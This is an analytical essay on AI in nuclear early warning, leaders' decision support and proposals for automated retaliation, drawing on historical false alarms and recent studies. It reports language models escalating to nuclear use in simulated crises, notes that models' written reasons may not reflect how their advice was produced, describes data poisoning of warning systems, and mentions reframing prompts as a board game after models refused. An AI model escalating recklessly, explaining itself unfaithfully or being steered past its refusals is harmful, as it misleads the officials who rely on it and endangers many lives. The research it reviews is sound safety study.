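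*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI responsible for merging all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape imitates everything the sensors would report. An AI that relied on the NORAD computer would have had no sign that the attack was not real, but one connected directly to the radars could have detected that they were reporting no attack.

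At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display then cleared and showed land-based missiles instead, and screens at the Pentagon also began to show an attack. Hart and Goldwater report that within minutes staff at every command post had decided the data were wrong, because the sensors were detecting nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

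A faulty chip caused the false alert. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s. The chip cost 46 cents, according to the New York Times' *Causes of False Missile Alerts*. The same chip had caused a six-second false warning on May 28, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. It caused another alert on June 6 while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and a program change meant to recognize the error did not immediately recognize it.

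On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then several more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a malfunction because he distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve far more than a handful of missiles. Getto (2026) writes in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that Petrov did not report the alert, but Petrov later said he told his superiors it was false. Radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket engines.

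Getto presents the Petrov incident as a case of automation bias, but Petrov did not defer to the machine. Getto argues more convincingly that a modern system might have given Petrov dozens of confident alerts at once. The small number of missiles reported was one of his main reasons for doubting the warning.

On January 25, 1995, a Russian radar picked up a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It resembled a missile fired from a submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. They tracked the rocket for several minutes until they saw that it was not heading for Russia. Analysts disagree about how dangerous this was, since the two sides were not in a crisis.

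### Why most alarms are false

If real attacks are rare enough, most of the alarms from even a very accurate system will be false. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of periods without an attack. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

In 10 million such periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms in the remaining periods. So only 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms would be genuine, or about 1%. In general, if *p* is the prior chance of attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

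*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Detection falls to 90% | 0.9% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls by 80%, to 0.02% | 4.7% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.001% | 50% |
| Prior chance falls to 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Prior chance rises to 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Prior chance rises to 1 in 100 | 91% |

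Detecting more real attacks barely changes the chance that a given alarm is real. Reducing false alarms raises that chance a lot, but even after an 80% cut like the one in the Space Force trial, about 19 of every 20 alarms would still be false.

The chance of an attack before the alarm sounds matters as much as the false-alarm rate, and no sensor can measure it. Estimating it takes a political judgment about whether the other side has any reason to attack. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a threat. The same alarm that is probably false on a quiet day is as likely to be true as false if the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because more missiles and aircraft are moving and more attempts are made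 to interfere with sensors.

Even a 1% chance of nuclear attack is an enormous risk. It can justify starting bomber engines, which crews can shut down again, but not a nuclear launch.

### When two sensors help

If a satellite and a radar each have the error rates in the example, and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in only one period in a million. An alarm from both would be genuine about 91% of the time. The detection rate would fall from 99% to 98%, because a real attack would have to trigger both.

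That improvement disappears quickly if the sensors' errors have a common cause. If 1 in 100 of each sensor's false alarms comes from something that triggers both, an alarm from both is genuine only 47% of the time. The figure falls to 9% if 1 in 10 does, and if all of them do, the second sensor adds nothing.

The 1979 training tape was a common cause of this kind because it simulated a whole attack inside the computer that combined the data. In 1980 the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's messages about submarine missiles with data they received directly from the sensors. After the incidents, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to make that comparison, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A modern system that merges all the data is convenient, but it can prevent this comparison unless the separate feeds remain available. Comparing two AI programs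 trained on the same data would be a poor substitute because they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Combining intelligence reports with sensor data adds another source of error. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American analyst used a language model in spring 2026 to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Although this was not a missile warning, a similar false report just before a sensor failed could raise an officer's estimate of the chance of attack.

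### Learning without real attacks

A program can learn to distinguish a missile from a cloud because tests and wars have provided many examples of missiles. Distinguishing an attack from a test is much harder to learn because no one has sensor records of a large nuclear attack. In March 1980, for example, one of the four threat assessment conferences followed a Soviet training exercise in which submarines fired four missiles, one of which seemed to be on an unusual course.

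Developers can fill the gap in training data with simulations, but then the program learns what its designers imagine an attack would look like. The 1979 tape was also a simulation, and a program trained on similar material might have been more likely than the crews to classify it as a real attack.

The lack of examples also affects testing, because engineers cannot measure how reliably a program recognizes a real attack in the way they can measure its false alarms. To be 95% confident that a program wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless events, they would need to test it on about 300,000 such events without a single error, or nearly four years' worth at the Space Force's current rate. They would have to start again after any major retraining.

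Unfamiliar inputs are a related problem. Stengel says that when countries change their weapons, developers have to add the new ones to the training scenarios, so for a time the program may not have been trained on a weapon that already exists. Hypersonic weapons, some of which glide and maneuver, look dimmer and are harder to track. Sunlight on clouds caused a false alarm in a Soviet system in 1983, and a machine-learning system could make the same error if its training had not included that lighting. People also misjudge new things, but Petrov knew his system was new and allowed for it, whereas a program may assign a high confidence score to something unlike its training examples.

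An adversary can also deliberately cause errors in an early-warning program. It could shape a missile's flight so that the program classifies it as a false track, or plant misleading examples in the training data (data poisoning). It might not even need access to the computers, because a program that learns from operational logs could come to classify a certain kind of flight as harmless if a country flew it often enough. Shanahan warns that an error from a flawed or manipulated model could spread through connected systems, and that adversaries could use language models to produce disinformation that distorts the indicators of a coming attack.

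These are possibilities, and no public case involves a nuclear warning system. A nuclear-armed opponent would have more reason to hide an attack than to fake one. But it might fake several attacks first so that crews would stop trusting their warning data. Senators Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry in 1980. The crews had recognized the bad data, but the senators were not sure the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

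### The case for using AI

Supporters of AI in early warning can point to the same history, because machines caused or passed on most of the famous false alarms, and better machines could catch some of these errors. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with known signatures and spot unusual patterns that indicate a broken sensor. Satellites already compared signatures in 1980, but a program that weighs dozens of features at once should compare them better.

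The second is plausible but does not always need AI. NORAD dealt with the faulty chip by adding ordinary error-checking code, changing the format of its test messages and installing a display of what it was sending out. GAO (1985), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, still found incompatible computers in the warning system and no uninterruptible power supply at its central command center. Fixing such problems is probably safer than using machine learning.

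The strongest argument for AI is the amount of data that must be sorted. An officer in charge of FORGE says that the old system cannot process everything the new satellites will send, and Stengel adds that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Without some automatic sorting, crews could miss a real launch among the false tracks. Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the Space Force program, wants to reduce what operators must read and evaluate until "all they have to do is make the final decision." That would save effort, but crews in 1980 were practiced at rejecting bad data because they did it constantly. Crews who saw only the few alarms that passed a filter would have less practice, and would find each alarm more convincing.

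AI could also give leaders more time to think by resolving conflicting signals sooner. The gain from software alone is probably small, because satellites already detect a launch almost at once and the long wait is for the missile to come within radar range. New satellites in lower orbits may shorten that wait by tracking missiles after their engines burn out, and software would be needed to interpret the tracks.

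The software's risk depends on what it is allowed to do with its conclusions. A program that only flags alarms as possibly false, and leaves the original data on the screen, could have helped during the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. If it flagged the warning of a real attack as possibly false, it might delay the response, but the delay would matter much less to a country that did not plan to launch on warning.

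## AI advice to leaders and planners

Early-warning software is meant to detect missiles in flight, while decision-support systems are used for questions that sensor data cannot settle, such as why an adversary has moved its forces, what it will do next and which response would work best. The narrower pledges do not restrict this kind of advice because a person still decides, though the American pledge requires a human in the loop for "informing" the president.

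### What military commands want

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) wants AI tools for decision support and wargaming. According to GovCIO Media, its commander, Admiral Correll, says these tools can quickly model missions to support leaders' objectives, but that AI will not replace humans for key decisions. He also thinks the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology, partly because separate agencies and commands don't share their intelligence data.

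Correll's predecessor, General Cotton, said in October 2024 that AI provides "decision advantage" and helps integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. The term roughly means deciding faster than an opponent and with better information. Speed and better information can conflict, because checking information takes time. Correll seems aware of the problem. Breaking Defense quotes his warning that adversaries could use AI "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks."

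These remarks describe aims and do not show what STRATCOM already has in service. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) cites a 2018 RAND study's estimate that an AI could be giving advice by 2040. Correll's plans suggest that planners, at least, may get such advice much sooner.

Conventional forces are further along in using AI to advise commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which identifies targets and combines data for commanders. With Maven, a team of 20 in one Army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days.

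Advice about a nuclear crisis might start with an ordinary request. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of US European Command giving a language model data on Russian troop movements and asking how to deter Moscow. The request doesn't involve a launch decision, but the command's choice could affect whether the president later faces one.

### How advice can shape a human decision

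Whoever writes the president's list of strike options influences the decision without making it. If the list came from software and contained three strikes and no plan for waiting, the president could still wait, but nobody would have worked out what to do in the meantime. A president with less than ten minutes to decide is unlikely to work that out alone.

The wording of each option can also affect a leader's choice. A program could accurately describe the same strike as "a limited response" or as "the first use of nuclear weapons since 1945."

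An AI system's stated confidence in a nuclear warning is hard to judge. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) imagine an official who receives an AI assessment that a launch is 94% probable. A weather service can test its 94% forecasts by checking whether it rained on 94% of the days that received them. Nobody can make that check for nuclear attacks, so the official would have no track record for judging the figure, even though it looks like a measurement.

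Nazir and Imtiaz contrast an official who cannot reconstruct the model's reasoning with Petrov, who in 1983 knew how his satellites might fail. Language models can write out reasons for their advice, but those reasons may not have produced it.

Human advisers also leave out options, choose flattering words and hide their motives. But a president can question them, usually knows something about their records and biases, and can compare advice from several of them. That comparison would lose much of its value if the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the STRATCOM commander had all prepared with the same AI model.

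### Experiments on automation bias

The best evidence on how people treat AI advice in a military setting comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a plane as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

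Participants changed their answer after AI advice 23% of the time. The rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% among people with the least background, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Telling participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing raised the rate by less than two percentage points. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake, and these figures measure reliance on AI more than automation bias.

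Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for other differences between the groups.

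The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer, and to count keeping that answer as a rejection. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, nearly all of them.

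A result more relevant to stated confidence is that cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they read that testing was still going on. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experiment randomized whether the advice was correct, so cadets could not use the label to tell which advice to follow. They were responding to a claim about testing, and a contractor's claim might affect a real staff in the same way.

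The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, and training may explain it, but so might other factors. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier. Cadets are also far junior to the colonels and generals who would brief a president, so the result may not hold for them.

The larger difficulty in applying these results to nuclear decisions is that the aircraft task has a right answer, which participants could check against a guide in the easier rounds. Leaders have no such guide to whether Moscow intends to attack. The experiment also could not measure mistakes of omission, when people fail to act because the system raised no alert. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems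 whose accuracy varies. As software improves, people could therefore become less likely to catch its remaining errors.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers began testing language models in simulated wars before there was much evidence of how officials would use them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five were prone to sudden escalation, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. When one model, which had not gone through the usual training on human feedback, launched a full nuclear attack, its stated reason was "I just want to have peace in the world." In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without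 nuclear options. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

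At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. The opponent backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, though models sometimes reduced the violence. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and a random "accident" in the simulation raised it to the maximum.

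Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios.

The models' forecasts come closest to what a planner might ask for. They were fairly accurate in games without a deadline, but some failed when accuracy mattered most. In one game, GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, and Claude, which was close to victory, took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. A human analyst would also have to base much of their judgment on an adversary's past restraint.

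Two later studies asked models for advice directly. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against a country without nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models short scenarios and asked them to recommend one of a fixed set of actions to a particular country. Jensen and his colleagues work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at the company Scale AI.

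| | Payne | Touchent | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the model | Leader | Adviser | Adviser |
| Size | 21 games, 329 turns | 30 runs for each model, scenario and language | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers |
| What the rules reward | Escalating further than the opponent | Launching, which always wins | Nothing; no answer counts as correct |
| Nuclear results | Tactical use in 95% of games | Launches in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the conditions | Nuclear threat or use in 8% to 23% of answers about escalation, depending on the model |

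GPT-5.2 was included in all three tests. It recommended a launch in 93% to 100% of Touchent's runs, whatever the scenario or language. In the benchmark, no model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in more than 23% of its answers about escalation, and most of those choices were threats. The rules of each test evidently affected the result at least as much as the model did.

Small changes within a test also had large effects. In one of Touchent's scenarios, the adviser's country was certain to win without a launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese or French. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French. Adding an instruction to write the analysis in English raised Sonnet's rate from 40% to 93%. Touchent did not test Chinese or Russian.

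Jensen and colleagues found that seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the situations were otherwise identical. The benchmark cannot show whether this is sound strategy or a stereotype. The answer would matter to an American planner who used a model to predict North Korea's behavior.

Individual models also often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For about a third of these questions, at least two of the five answers differed from the most common one. A planner who asked only once would not see that another run might have produced a different recommendation.

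### What the games show about real leaders

Critics have a good objection to the most alarming figures from Payne's games. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* argues that chance explains why GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war and Claude did not. An accident could raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and the lowest such action was only nine steps below strategic war. Claude often stopped two steps short of strategic war, so an accident of two or three steps could have taken it there too. Payne discloses the accidents, but his counts include the moves they produced, so accidents may also have raised the 95% figure for tactical nuclear use.

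A bigger problem is that the scoring rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made concessions would generally lose ground, so the absence of concessions is much less surprising than it sounds. Touchent's game rewards a launch even more directly, since launching guarantees victory with no possibility of retaliation. It also frames the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked outright about a nuclear strike.

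Payne also gave the leaders personalities, and described one as unpredictable and willing to take risks. He defends this by noting that every model played both sides and kept its own style. That is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but weaker evidence of how any of them would advise a cautious president whose country is at risk.

No person received advice in any of these studies, so the games cannot show whether a leader would follow a model's recommendation. The aircraft experiments also cannot show how people treat advice about nuclear war. A more useful experiment would put experienced officers through a simulated nuclear crisis, give some of them AI advice that was occasionally bad, and compare their decisions with those of officers who received no AI advice.

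Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He sees the games as a tool for studying strategy once researchers know where models reason like people and where they do not, though he did not run human players through the same game. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested, as he expected they soon would.

This research supports the finding that a model's advice can change with a deadline, the language of the question, the country involved or simply another run. A user might not notice any of these influences. Nazir and Imtiaz go too far in claiming that the research "proved" AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, which is less well supported.

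Nazir and Imtiaz are more persuasive about wargames. They argue that if a pre-emptive strike comes out as the best move in six out of ten AI wargame simulations, planners may let that number influence how they judge a real threat. Payne's scoring rule shows how such a number could arise. It rewarded escalation, and nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, so planners who remembered only the percentage would have learned something false about war.

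### The case for decision support

One argument for these systems is that they could model missions faster and so give the president more options during a crisis, including smaller or conventional strikes. More options could make restraint easier, but they could also make nuclear use look more manageable, so the benefit depends partly on whether the options include ways to avoid a strike.

Faster checking is a more straightforward benefit. Agahi thinks AI could improve how nuclear command systems process, verify and present information, and Correll expects earlier warning from AI to give leaders more time. A program that compared a claim about enemy movements with thousands of reports and showed the conflicting ones would help staff regardless of what the program recommended. Staff could also check the output by opening the reports, which they can't do with a forecast of an enemy's intentions.

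Advocates also hope that AI advice will reduce panic. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* suggests that models can generate ideas without human bias or emotion. The strongest historical example is from 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result.

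The hope is only partly justified. Models learn from human writing, and in these tests their answers changed with the framing, much as people's do. Fear can also be useful in a nuclear crisis. Payne believes that intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack the emotional part of the taboo against nuclear weapons.

Most proposed safeguards concern testing and training. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly, shuffling the options, changing the countries and checking whether the list of options leaves out answers the model would otherwise give. Payne would add tests with and without time pressure. Staff could repeat a question in seconds and show the president how much the answers varied. But consistent advice can still be bad. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every one of Touchent's English runs.

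Kahn and colleagues point to research showing that the most effective designs make users question a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust worse. In the aircraft experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected some of them from being swayed by it. Warning teams and advisers could take the same easy precaution by recording their judgment before they read the model's output.

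Nazir and Imtiaz favor a safeguard called "default-to-delay," under which unusual inputs would make a nuclear command system slow down instead of issuing a faster alert. For an advisory system, this could mean withholding a ranking of strikes when the evidence conflicts and listing what the staff should check. The safeguard is better suited to a country that can wait before launching than to one that plans to launch on warning. An enemy could also try to trigger the delay by feeding the system unusual data.

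## Short decision times and the case for automatic retaliation

A safeguard that slows a decision helps only if there is time to spare. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Two American analysts argued in 2019 that newer weapons were leaving so little time to respond that a machine might have to choose the response. But the pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from the aim of launching land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can give up that aim and still retaliate.

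### How much time a leader has

A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in half the time of one from Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service. Blair (2018) estimates in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that as many as 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order, and the timeline below bases its deadline on that estimate. It also assumes that warning teams need three minutes to assess the data, that connecting and briefing the president takes another three, and that coastal radars detect a submarine's missile four minutes after launch.

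| Event | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Minute 0 | Minute 0 |
| Satellites detect it | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
| Radars detect it | Minute 10 | Minute 4 |
| Warning teams finish their assessment | Minute 13 | Minute 7 |
| The president has heard his options | Minute 16 | Minute 10 |
| Last moment to order all the ICBMs to launch | Minute 25 | Minute 10 |
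| Impact | Minute 30 | Minute 15 |
| Time left to decide | 9 minutes | None |

A president who acted on satellite reports alone would have about 18 minutes in the first case and three in the second. Waiting for radar therefore halves his time against a Russian ICBM but gives him an independent check against a false alarm.

Published estimates of decision time vary widely. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, quote an estimate of "at most twelve minutes," while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best. The estimates probably differ because they allow different amounts of time for ruling out a false alarm. In Lewis's title, "launch under attack" means launch on warning, but the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reserves the phrase for a launch after the first explosions.

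Blair writes that in some situations the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) may have only 30 seconds to brief the president, who may then have six minutes or less to decide. The president may have to do so without other advisers. In exercises and real incidents over the decade before Blair wrote, key advisers were often not notified in time, and sometimes none joined the call.

The deadline in the table applies only to ICBMs. American submarines might not fire before an enemy submarine's missile landed, but those at sea could still fire later. But an attack on the president could kill him before he had decided anything. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, calls an attack aimed at national leaders the most worrisome threat to decision time.

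### What newer weapons and faster wars change

Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, quote a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, it would cover only about 550 kilometers in that time, so the launcher would have to be fairly close to the target.

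Hypersonic glide vehicles have a long range because a large rocket carries them up before they glide down. O'Brien (2019) points out in *Whither Skynet?* that over a long distance they are slower than an ordinary ICBM, which gives leaders more time. But a president might not learn where the vehicles were heading until late in the flight.

Long-range hypersonic weapons may also arrive from an unexpected direction. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and that in 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from the south. A president facing such an attack might have satellite reports but no radar confirmation. These weapons therefore threaten his certainty that an attack is real more than the time he has to decide.

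Ordinary cruise missiles fired from submarines are a more serious threat to a leader's decision time, because they fly low and sensors may miss them. O'Brien accepts this but says that Washington has faced the same danger for decades.

Attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could leave a president unable to see an attack or send an order, which gives him another reason to hurry even though missiles would arrive no sooner. John Hyten, a former head of STRATCOM, called the main warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets." The United States has several ways to send an order, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines, but fewer ways to replace lost warning data, which an automated retaliation system would also need.

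AI could also speed up conventional war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, suggest that a government afraid of rapid conventional defeat might automate its nuclear forces in case the enemy went on to kill its leaders. Faster fighting could take away the days or weeks leaders normally have to work out what an opponent wants. But it would not shorten a missile's flight, and a quick defeat on land would not disarm submarines at sea.

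### The argument for automation, premise by premise

The case for automatic retaliation has four premises. Leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. An attack could kill them before they give an order. A rival who doubts that retaliation will follow is more likely to attack. A machine that retaliates without an order from leaders removes that doubt.

Lowther and McGiffin themselves date the 30-minute and 15-minute flight times to the beginning of the missile age, so the claim that time is shrinking is only partly right. The biggest change since then is the increase in the number of weapons that sensors may detect late or not at all, and a machine cannot respond to a launch that its sensors have missed.

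The danger to leaders is a more convincing argument for automation, since a missile from a nearby submarine could reach Washington before the president had given an order. But automation is not the only remedy. According to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The United States cut this back at the end of the Cold War because it could weaken civilian control. Giving the same authority to a machine would raise that objection again, and a machine, unlike a commander, could not refuse to launch.

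Doubt about retaliation can invite an attack, but the amount of doubt matters. Blair writes that the United States typically has two submarines in the Pacific ready to fire about 200 warheads quickly. A rival who put the chance of retaliation at 90% would still have very little reason to attack, so raising the figure to 100% might add little deterrence.

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best case that a machine removes doubt about retaliation. An article in War on the Rocks cites his "little black box," an automatic launch device whose response depends only on what the enemy does. The more automatic the response, the less the enemy gains by testing the other side's resolve. This works only if the enemy knows about the device, believes it is switched on and cannot blind or fool it. Schwartz and Horowitz add that no government is likely to share the source code as proof, and that governments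 might bluff about having such a system. A real system would also create new doubt about whether it might fire when nobody had attacked.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider such a system. They first discussed three other responses to shorter warning times. The country could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place its own fast or hard-to-detect weapons near its rivals, so that those rivals faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate.

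Their fourth option was an NC3 system based on AI. The president would approve responses to various kinds of attack in advance, and the AI would detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the strike. Lowther and McGiffin stress that this would be more than a dead man's switch, since "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment" of the threat.

That difference makes their system riskier than Russia's Perimeter, at least as most accounts describe it. Perimeter waits for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. The American system would act on an incoming threat, before anything had exploded, so it would amount to automated launch on warning. A convincing false alarm could start a war even if the president were alive and reachable. The system would also break the later American promise to keep a human in the loop.

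Lowther and McGiffin are less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They admit that AI "is no panacea" and that it cannot learn about nuclear war through repeated play, as a program learns the board game Go. At one point they say AI is best suited to helping humans detect an attack and pick a planned response, a much milder proposal. They conclude that their primary concern is not which option the country chooses. Field (2019) reported their solution in *Strangelove redux* as giving AI "control over the launch button." This fairly describes the fourth option but omits how tentative they were about it.

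O'Brien replied a month later that the threat was exaggerated and the remedy dangerous. An enemy has good reason to feed false data to sensors before a war and to destroy sensors and communications once it begins. In Go, by contrast, both players can see every piece. O'Brien thought that humans would struggle with missing or false data and that a computer might do far worse. AI has improved so much since 2019 that his comparison between people and computers is less certain. But better reasoning cannot restore data that an enemy has destroyed, and a machine with authority to launch would have to act on the remaining data or do nothing.

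O'Brien supports using AI in intelligence work. In 1962, American intelligence photographed a Soviet ship loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software might have made the connection in time. He wants AI to help leaders in this way but leave the launch decision to them, partly because nobody can hold a computer accountable.

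### Whether automated threats are more credible

Schwartz and Horowitz offer the best evidence on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Their August 2026 article draws on experiments they published in January. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) describes those experiments in full. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

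In one version, humans kept control of the launch, and in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the second they had also confirmed that the automated system was on.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
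|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | None found; about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No significant change | Down about 9 percentage points |
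| Effect on the perceived risk of an accident | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No significant change |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat under Putin's control. That survey explicitly stated that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the second survey because it might have exaggerated the effect. In the second survey, the threat was still more credible when automated, but the effect on willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

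Oddly, automation made the members of Parliament more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify. The study did not test either explanation. It was also small, and members who read both versions may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

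The August article says that automation made the threats "more credible and more effective" in substance, but later says that the members of Parliament did not find them more credible. It also calls the effects modest, which seems right.

These results give Lowther and McGiffin only limited support. The experiments tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion. Such a threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could devastate Russia. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already much more believable, so automating it would add less credibility. Participants also knew for certain that the system was on, while a real government would have to judge whether Russia was bluffing.

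The findings are more worrying for what they suggest an aggressor might try. A leader who expected even a small advantage from an automated threat might want such a system, or pretend to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz still advise NATO countries against building one, and recommend that NATO practice responding to such a threat.

### A test with numbers

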